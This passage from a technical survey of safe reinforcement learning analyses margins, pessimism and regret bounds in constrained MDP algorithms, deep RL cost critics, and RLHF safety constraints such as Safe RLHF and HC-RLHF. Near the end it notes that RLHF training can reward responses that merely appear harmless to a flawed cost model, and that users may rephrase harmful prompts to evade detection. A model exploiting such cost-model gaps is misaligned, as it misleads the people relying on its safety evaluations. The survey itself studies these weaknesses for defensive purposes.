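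The best policy π⋆ may still be excluded, because its cost is often exactly b and its margin is positive. The regret proof deals with this by mixing π⋆ with π⁰, giving π⋆ as much weight as the pessimistic limit allows. By the argument for the price of a margin, the mixture loses reward of order (H/ζ⁰) κₖ(π⋆). To make up for this, the algorithm adds an unusually large bonus to each estimated reward:

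(1 + HS)(1 + 4H/ζ⁰) β.

With this bonus, the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least the true reward of π⋆. The regret in an episode is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. This amount shrinks as the learner visits the same states and actions again, and over K episodes it adds up to order √K. The complete bound is

Regret ≤ order of H³√(S³AK)/ζ⁰ + H⁵S³A/min(ζ⁰, (ζ⁰)²),

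up to logarithms, with every episode feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term includes the reward lost while the learner runs only π⁰. OptPess-PrimalDual has the same leading term.

The initial phase can be extremely long. In an example with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a slack of 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a run of 10 billion episodes, the penalty is still about 6.3 after 10,000 visits to an action, although the action's true cost is at most 1. Even if π⁰ visits the same state at each step in every episode, the learner in this example has to run π⁰ more than 600 million times before it can switch to the linear programme.

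### DOPE

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reports an implementation of OptPess-LP that kept using the safe policy for very long stretches. The paper's own algorithm makes exploration easier in two ways.

It uses narrower confidence intervals for the transitions. Each next state gets its own interval, which is narrow when that state is very likely or very unlikely. With 100 equally likely next states, the interval widths add up to about a fifth of the total in OptPess-LP, ignoring lower-order terms. In general, the sum grows like √S instead of S.

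It adds a further kind of optimism. The learner considers every transition model consistent with the data, instead of planning with the average of past transitions. It picks the policy and model that together maximize the optimistic reward.

The cost penalty prevents a favourable choice of model from making a dangerous policy look safe. Let ε be the part of a policy's total penalty that covers errors in the transitions. A permitted policy has a cost of at most b − ε in the chosen model. Bura and colleagues prove that its true cost is at most ε higher, so the true cost is at most b.

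DOPE's regret bound is of order H³S√(AK)/ζ⁰, smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S. DOPE runs only the safe policy for the first S²AH⁴/(ζ⁰)² episodes, up to constants and logarithms.

One experiment is about streaming media to a device. The state is the number of packets in a buffer that holds up to 20. In each of 10 steps, the learner picks fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or slow service, which delivers one with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using fast service at most 5 times per episode on average. The safe policy was the best policy under a limit of 1, so its slack was 4.

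Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit, while an algorithm without pessimism broke it often. DOPE's regret at first grew in proportion to the number of episodes and then slowed to the expected square-root rate, but OptPess-LP's regret had not slowed by the end of the experiment. This may be because OptPess-LP's initial phase can last longer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give an initial phase of up to about 550,000 episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP.

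This evidence is stronger in one respect than the experiments with fixed or shrinking margins, because Bura and colleagues kept the confidence intervals and cost functions of the original algorithms and did not choose a smaller margin by trial. However, the problems were small, and the safe policy in this one had 80 per cent of the largest possible slack. A safe policy with less slack actually gave somewhat lower regret, presumably because it earned more during the initial phase.

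A later algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the dependence on the length of the episode. Zuo and Stradi list its leading term as H^(5/2)S√(AK)/ζ⁰.

### Mixing in the safe policy with a calculated probability

OptPess-LP and DOPE learn nothing about most other policies while they run only the safe policy. S-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and co-authors (2025), starts exploring in the first episode. It also handles losses that an adversary chooses, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution.

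S-OPS selects a candidate policy using optimistic cost estimates, so with high probability it never rules out a policy that is truly feasible. It then calculates an upper bound w on the candidate's cost. If w is above b, it picks one of the two policies at random for the whole episode, as described in the first section. The probability of the safe policy is

p = (w − b)/(w − c⁰)

which keeps the expected cost of the episode at or below p c⁰ + (1 − p) w = b. With several constraints, it uses the largest of these probabilities.

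Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the limit is 5 and the safe policy's cost is at most 4.5. In the first episode w is 10, so the learner runs the candidate with a probability of about 9 per cent. This probability rises to 33 per cent when w falls to 6, and to 83 per cent when w falls to 5.1. If the safe policy's cost is only 2, the learner can run the candidate with a probability of 37.5 per cent from the start.

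The original analysis gave a regret of order √T/(ζ⁰)² when the slack is below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to √T/ζ⁰ without changing the mixing rule. The formula for p implies that

p ≤ (1 − p)(w − b)/ζ⁰.

The excess w − b therefore counts only in proportion to 1 − p, the probability that the learner runs the candidate. The learner learns about the candidate in the episodes when it runs it, so the weighted excesses add up to order √T. The earlier analysis bounded the excesses without these weights.

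The bound is still weak when the known policy is barely safe. With ζ⁰ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.5, for example, much safer policies exist but the learner doesn't know them. Zuo and Stradi propose MA-OPS, which looks for such a policy before it starts to minimise the loss. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest possible slack and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it has found. The search ends when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, which guarantees a slack of at least ζ/2. The mixing rule keeps every episode of the search feasible. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the new policy as its safe policy.

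Leaving out the size of the problem, the regret is of order

√T/ζ + 1/(ζ⁰ζ).

In this example, the leading term for MA-OPS is ten times smaller than for S-OPS, but the search adds a large fixed loss. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the MA-OPS bound drops below the S-OPS bound only after about 1.8 billion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

#### Why safe exploration has a minimum cost

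Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that keeps every episode feasible can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors.

To see where √T/ζ comes from, consider an attractive action whose cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it. The learner can't reliably tell these cases apart within T episodes, so to be safe in both, it has to give other actions a probability of order 1/(ζ√T) in every episode. If the action's cost was at the limit, this caution adds a loss of order √T/ζ over the run.

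To see where 1/(ζ⁰ζ) comes from, suppose there are two attractive actions, one with a slack of ζ and one that breaks the limit, and the learner does not know which is which. A policy that is safe either way can give the two actions a total probability of only order ζ⁰/ζ. Each attempt provides information proportional to ζ², so the information per episode is of order ζ⁰ζ. The learner therefore needs about 1/(ζ⁰ζ) episodes to tell the actions apart, and it loses a constant amount of reward in each.

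If nobody knows a safe policy, CV-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and co-authors, finds one by trial. It breaks the limit during the search, but its strong violation is of order 1/ζ⁴ and doesn't grow with T beyond logarithmic factors.

### Linear CMDPs and adversarial costs

All these CMDP algorithms keep separate estimates for every state-action pair, which is impractical when there are many states. A linear CMDP instead describes each pair by a known vector of d features and assumes that losses, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in these features. The amount of data the learner needs then depends on d rather than on the number of states.

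*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* achieves regret and strong violation of order √K in this setting when an adversary chooses new losses and costs for every episode. The best earlier algorithm for adversarial losses, which assumed costs from a fixed distribution, had regret and net violation of order K^(3/4). It added a little randomness to each policy to keep the dual variable stable. In a linear CMDP, this randomness complicates the set of possible value functions and widens the confidence bounds. The new algorithm keeps the dual variable stable with an adaptive regulariser instead.

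It needs neither a known safe policy nor Slater's condition, but its guarantee is much weaker than per-episode feasibility. With all constants set to 1, the bound would allow a run of 10,000 episodes to exceed the limit by 1 in each of the first 100 episodes, or by 0.01 in every episode.

The difference comes from the costs more than from the linear features. A confidence interval for the next episode's cost can narrow only if past costs help predict future ones. If an adversary can replace the cost function after the learner picks its policy, a long record of safe episodes does not help. The learner would need a policy that is safe under every cost function the adversary might choose to guarantee feasibility. MA-OPS avoids this problem because only its losses are adversarial.

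Intervals can also narrow in linear CMDPs when losses and costs come from fixed distributions. For Peng and co-authors (2026), the paper's comparison table lists a rate of √K for both regret and strong violation under Slater's condition, and K^(3/4) without it. These rates also bound a total that grows over the run.

### Barriers and safe gradient steps

A neural network policy has no table of visit counts from which to calculate confidence intervals. Two other approaches build the limit into the update of the policy's parameters θ.

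A logarithmic barrier changes the objective to

R(π) + μ log(b − C(π)), with a small constant μ > 0.

The added term falls without limit as the cost approaches b. At the best policy, the barrier's marginal penalty on cost, μ/(b − C(π)), equals the reward gained per extra unit of cost. This penalty plays the role of the dual variable λ, so the barrier produces a margin of μ/λ, which is larger where reducing the cost sacrifices little reward. In the problem with the cautious and the risky action, where λ is 1 and the limit is 0.3, setting μ = 0.02 makes the policy choose the risky action with probability 0.28.

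The barrier is defined only inside the limit, so the learner again has to start with a feasible policy. It also has to know its current slack accurately. If it estimates a slack of 0.05 with an error of up to 0.06, the policy may already be over the limit, and the barrier would not show it. Even with exact values, a large gradient step can take the policy over the limit. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) describes IPO, a barrier method, as keeping the constraints satisfied during training but lacking formal convergence guarantees.

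Their own method, RL-SGF, is based on the safe gradient flow, a continuous-time procedure that never leaves the feasible region if it starts inside. Let g(θ) = C(π_θ) − b. Each update picks the new parameters y that minimise

−∇R(θ) · (y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h)

subject to αh g(θ) + ∇g(θ) · (y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where h is the step size and α > 0 controls how quickly the policy may approach the limit. If h is small enough, the squared term covers any curvature in g, so the true value g(y) is at most g(θ) + ∇g(θ) · (y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h). Together with the constraint, this gives

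g(y) ≤ (1 − αh) g(θ).

A feasible policy therefore stays feasible, and each update uses at most a fraction αh of the remaining slack. With αh = 0.1, at least about 35 per cent of the initial slack remains after ten updates.

The update moves in the same kind of direction as a primal-dual method, with a weight on the constraint. But it recalculates this weight at each update from the current slack and slopes, so it has no multiplier that can lag behind the policy.

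In practice, the learner has to estimate g and the slopes by running the current policy. Mestres and colleagues show that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the number of episodes per update is large enough. For small updates, the required number grows as the inverse square of the slack. If the largest possible total cost is 10, δ is 0.01 and αh is 0.1, estimating the cost takes about 4,500 episodes at a slack of 0.5 and 455,000 at a slack of 0.05. Estimating the slopes can take even more, particularly with many parameters.

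This probability applies to one update. For 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ would have to be about 0.000005, which requires about 2.7 times as many episodes for the cost estimate. The true chance of an unsafe update may also be higher than 2δ, because the error bound in the proof assumes a tolerance fixed in advance, but the required number of episodes depends on estimates from those same episodes. If the learner underestimates the cost, it appears to have more slack and needs fewer episodes to meet the condition.

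RL-SGF also has a weaker reward guarantee than OptPess-LP or DOPE. With enough episodes, it gets close to a policy that no small change can improve without breaking the limit, but a much better policy may exist.

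## Margins in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training

In deep reinforcement learning, designers who want a margin choose it by trial and error or derive it from rough measures of uncertainty, because a neural network has no table of visit counts and nobody can calculate the constants that set the margin in the theorems. Even the FlexDOME experiments, which were tabular, used only a hundred-thousandth of the theoretical margin.

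The simplest practical margin is a lowered cost limit. With Ĉ(π) for the average cost of recent episodes, the dual variable follows

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ(π) − b + κ)).

Part of the theory survives. The first section's bound on the sum of all excesses still holds, and over T updates the margin turns it into

Σ (Ĉ(πₜ) − b) ≤ λ/η − κT,

whatever method updates the policy. If η is 0.01 and the multiplier is 2 after 10,000 updates, a margin of 0.02 is enough to cancel the measured overshoot. But the proofs that limit λ in advance assume that the policy makes guaranteed progress at each price, and a neural network may not. The designer finds out only after the run whether κ was large enough.

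### A penalty that starts before the limit

A multiplier that starts at zero has no effect until the policy exceeds its limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that starts earlier. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that policy optimisation is often unstable near the limit, which is where this penalty is steepest. With g = C(π) − b, the method (PCPO) subtracts from the reward

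φ(g) = −(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ², and

φ(g) = τg − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise.

The upper line is the logarithmic barrier from the previous section. The lower line replaces it with a linear function near and beyond the limit, so the penalty is still defined when the policy exceeds the limit.

PCPO uses a margin that nobody sets directly. As with the earlier barrier, the margin equals the weight on the logarithm divided by λ, or 1/(τλ) here. The reward lost is at most 1/τ, which is also the penalty's contribution to Yang and colleagues' bound. But the penalty's slope never exceeds τ, so the penalty cannot keep the policy within the limit if an extra unit of cost adds more than τ to the reward.

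The experiments compared PCPO with six other methods on four simulated walking robots, using six random seeds. Each cost limit was half the cost of a learner without constraints. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for three of the methods. TRPO-Lagrangian uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and IPO is the barrier method from the previous section.

| Robot and cost limit | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO |
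|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1342, 239 | 1307, 259 | 1096, 247 |
| Walker, 333 | 3572, 313 | 2785, 295 | 3138, 344 |
| Ant, 465 | 3752, 449 | 3444, 467 | 3966, 505 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3747, 432 | 3303, 515 | 3835, 476 |

PCPO finished 3 to 6 per cent below each of the four limits. EPO, which uses an adaptive penalty, also met them all, but its rewards were 17 to 28 per cent lower. IPO exceeded three of the limits, although Mestres and colleagues describe it as keeping constraints satisfied during training, so an early penalty is not enough by itself.

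The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian, which Yang and colleagues present as evidence for the early penalty, does not isolate the penalty's effect, because PCPO also adds a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost. The bonus depends on the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises the cost can receive as large a bonus as one that lowers it.

Yang and colleagues also state that PCPO has lower cumulative violation than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows without limit. This is plausible for net violation, because a constant slack adds up over the run. The claim cannot hold for strong violation when the Lagrangian method's total stays bounded.

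### When the limit is zero

Some constraints leave no room for a margin. If every collision has a positive cost and the limit is zero, for example, the Slater gap is zero. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, propose an alternative for this case. Each update may change the policy only by a limited amount. Within that range, the algorithm estimates the lowest achievable cost, c_min, and requires

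C(π_new) ≤ C(π_old) − β (C(π_old) − c_min), with β = 0.75.

If the current cost is 20 and one update could reduce it to 16, the new cost must be at most 17. Within that limit, the algorithm tries to raise the reward. With β = 1 it becomes CPO, an older method that accepts only feasible policies. If CPO finds no feasible policy it can reach in one update, it reduces cost without regard to reward.

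Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with eleven methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. They ran each method with five seeds for 20 million steps and set every limit to zero. In the Point Goal task, a small robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
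| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

SB-TRPO combined useful rewards with fairly few violations, but in a harder task with buttons, more than half of its episodes contained a violation. CPO did equally well in one of the speed-limit tasks, with a reward of 880 and no measured cost, compared with a reward of 860 for SB-TRPO.

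The usual cost limit in Safety Gymnasium is 25, so a limit of zero is the largest possible margin. Even with that limit, PPO-Lagrangian, one of the older methods, had an average cost of 42. Its multiplier can only rise when the limit is zero, which makes the result very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. The experiment has no matching runs with a limit of 25, so it does not measure how much the lower limit helped.

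Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, describe another alternative to a margin. Their method first computes an improved policy that is guaranteed to be closer to the feasible set but may not be feasible, and then trains a neural network to imitate it. They prove convergence to the safe set and report results comparable to or better than those of highly tuned methods. A policy that approaches the safe set from outside can still exceed the limit before reaching it.

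### Pessimistic cost networks

Many deep learning methods estimate future reward and cost with separate networks, called critics. Kanwar and colleagues left critics out of SB-TRPO. Adding them on Point Goal roughly doubled the reward, from 2.4 to 5.0, but raised the cost from 18 to 25. Kanwar and colleagues argue that the policy becomes too risky because the reward critic is fairly accurate, while unsafe events are too rare for the cost critic to learn from quickly.

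A margin built into the critic can correct for this. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The training objective combines the usual prediction error with a term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions already in the data. Before acting, the learner samples actions until the critic rates one as safe enough. If none of 100 samples passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

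Their bound shows how the overestimate works as a margin. If b is the permitted failure probability, the new policy satisfies, with high probability,

failure probability ≤ b + e − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2d) γA/(1 − γ)².

Here e is the sampling error, Δ is the average overestimate, d limits how far one update may change the policy, and A is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on failure in any state. With γ = 0.99 and d = A = 0.01, the last term is 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Δ = 0.14 would cancel this term, but the designer cannot measure Δ without knowing the true failure probabilities.

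In tests on five simulated robot domains, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods. They do not claim zero failures, because the learner must fail a few times to learn what counts as a failure.

#### Using disagreement as a margin

The cost critic systematically underestimates the cost of the actions the policy picks, even when its errors average out to zero. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is off by 0.2 in a random direction. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.9 on average. With ten such actions, it is about 0.8. The critic then uses these low values as targets for earlier states, so the bias can build up.

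*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports severe underestimation of this kind in an off-policy method, which saves samples by reusing data from earlier policies. Errors in the cost estimate also do more harm than errors in the reward estimate. To improve a policy, the learner mainly needs to rank actions by reward, but it compares the cost with a fixed limit, so a cost estimate slightly on the wrong side of that limit moves the multiplier in the wrong direction.

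Their algorithm, CAL, trains several cost networks on the same data from different starting weights and uses

Q_upper(s, a) = mean of the estimates + k · standard deviation of the estimates.

Requiring the average of Q_upper to be at most b is the same as lowering the limit on the mean estimate by k times the average disagreement. Suppose four networks estimate a policy's cost as 20, 22, 24 and 26, so that the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. If b is 25, the policy satisfies the constraint with k = 0.5 but not with k = 2.

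This margin depends on the policy, like the confidence intervals in tabular reinforcement learning, but no theorem guarantees that it covers the error. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In PointButton2, a task where costs are rare, Q_upper did not exceed the true cost early in training, when the learner most needs protection.

CAL also adds a correction to the multiplier in proportion to the current excess, much like the one in Yu and Neely's algorithm. This keeps the policy in one region for longer, so the networks train on more data from that region and their estimates differ less, which automatically shrinks the margin.

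Wu and colleagues tested the margin and the correction to the multiplier separately, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Increasing k generally lowered the cost, both during training and in separate tests, until it began to limit the reward. With k = 0 there were far more violations, and in PointButton2 and CarButton1 the learner never converged to a policy within the limit. Without the correction to the multiplier, the cost oscillated badly even with the margin in place. The FlexDOME experiments showed the same pattern.

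In the main comparisons, which used six seeds and two families of robot tasks, CAL reached the rewards of the best on-policy methods with much less data and fewer violations. A test on a real advertising platform allowed only one policy update a week, each covering 51.2 million bids. In the fourth week, CAL missed advertisers' targets for return on investment in 17.3 per cent of cases, which is still far from zero violation. The best of the other methods missed them in 19.5 per cent of cases and brought in less than half as much in payments.

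*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a similar trade-off from varying the threshold of estimated risk at which the learner switches from a goal-seeking policy to a safety policy. On a pole-balancing task, high thresholds let the learner explore more but led to catastrophic safety results.

Underestimated costs still cause frequent violations in off-policy methods, according to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026). It discusses MICE (2025), which stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost around them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) aims for safety throughout learning by using a conservative policy obtained beforehand from existing data or a simulator. The learner explores optimistically with a learned model of the environment and switches to the conservative policy when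 a pessimistic prediction requires it. As in the tabular setting, the guarantee needs a safe starting point.

### A pessimistic limit on harm

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, trains a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the method maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using a multiplier that changes during training.

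The limit applies to the average cost because a limit on the cost of every possible response would be hard to enforce with neural networks, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out.

Safe RLHF has no margin and no guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds a margin and a guarantee. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on one set under a stricter limit and uses the other only for a final safety test.

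Let c̄ be the average cost of the candidate's responses to m test prompts and s their standard deviation. The candidate passes if

c̄ + t · s/√m ≤ b,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted failure probability δ. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the old model. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, provided that the average cost is normally distributed.

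During training, the limit is

average cost + K · standard deviation ≤ b, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the batch size and t is adjusted to each sample size. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and batches of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, while the factor t/√m in the final test is only 0.02. If the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 0, training aims for an average of −2.5, but the test requires only −0.1. The training margin is larger because each batch is small and because the algorithm checks many versions of the model against the same prompts.

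This design doesn't require known constants. The guarantee comes from the test alone, so K can be a rough guess, and a K that is too small only makes the candidate more likely to fail the test. But the guarantee covers only a single attempt. If a developer trains ten unsafe models and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65 per cent.

#### Results

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with b = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test and was safe on a large held-out set, so the runs did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of no failures in 30 runs would be about 4 per cent, so the result supports the claimed bound.

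They also varied the limit, with one training run per setting. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. This is what one would expect if the margin matters most when the limit is hard to reach, but single runs cannot establish it. (The printed algorithm compares the upper bound with zero even when b is not zero. For the proof to hold, b has to be subtracted first.)

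GPT-4o-mini compared responses from the two versions of LLaMA3.2-3B to 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF version more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times, and more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times. The difference in harmlessness is barely larger than chance would explain.

HC-RLHF's gain in helpfulness may come from its training algorithm, which differs from the one in the published version of Safe RLHF. The margin is probably not the cause, because a stricter limit can never raise the highest achievable reward. A comparison that changed only K would separate the two effects.

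### Errors that the margin does not cover

HC-RLHF's margin covers sampling error in the average of a learned cost, but not uncertainty about what that cost means. The cost model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its training objective depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the objective unchanged, but it raises an average of −2, which meets a limit of 0, to 3, which does not. Safe RLHF has extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down, so that zero is meant to separate the two. HC-RLHF removes these terms, so its limit of zero has no fixed relation to harm.

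A cost model can also misjudge particular kinds of response. Suppose it gives some harmful responses a cost of −5 when the right value is +5. If these make up 1 per cent of all responses, the average cost is off by 0.1. Training rewards the language model for responses that are helpful and appear harmless, so the share of misjudged responses may grow. At 10 per cent, the average is off by 1. The safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model, so it cannot detect this error, and more prompts would reduce only the sampling error.

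The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Suppose the average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and +4 on prompts that ask for something harmful. With 10 per cent harmful prompts, the overall average is −0.5 and the model meets the limit. With more than 20 per cent, it exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. A margin against such changes would have to be based on how far the mix could shift, and the training data contain no information about that.

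Rare, extreme costs make the test unreliable even when the cost model is right and the prompts stay the same. Suppose ordinary responses have a cost of −0.01 and one in 10,000 has a cost of 200. The true average is about +0.01, so the model is unsafe. But there is a 67 per cent chance that 4,000 test responses include none of the extreme ones, in which case the measured costs do not vary and the model passes. The test should pass an unsafe model at most 10 per cent of the time, but it exceeds that limit because it wrongly assumes that the average is normally distributed.

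Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only a known range of costs. A test using this inequality would reject this model but would need a larger margin. For costs between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the margin in the final test would rise from 0.1 to about 0.7.

A correct average can also hide harm. The cost model rated 1 to 3 per cent of the HC-RLHF models' responses as harmful, but very harmless responses offset them in the average, as under the net measure.

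One remedy is to change what the limit applies to. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) limits the probability that a run ever leaves a safe set, so an especially safe run cannot offset an unsafe one. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD (Chittepu et al., 2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.
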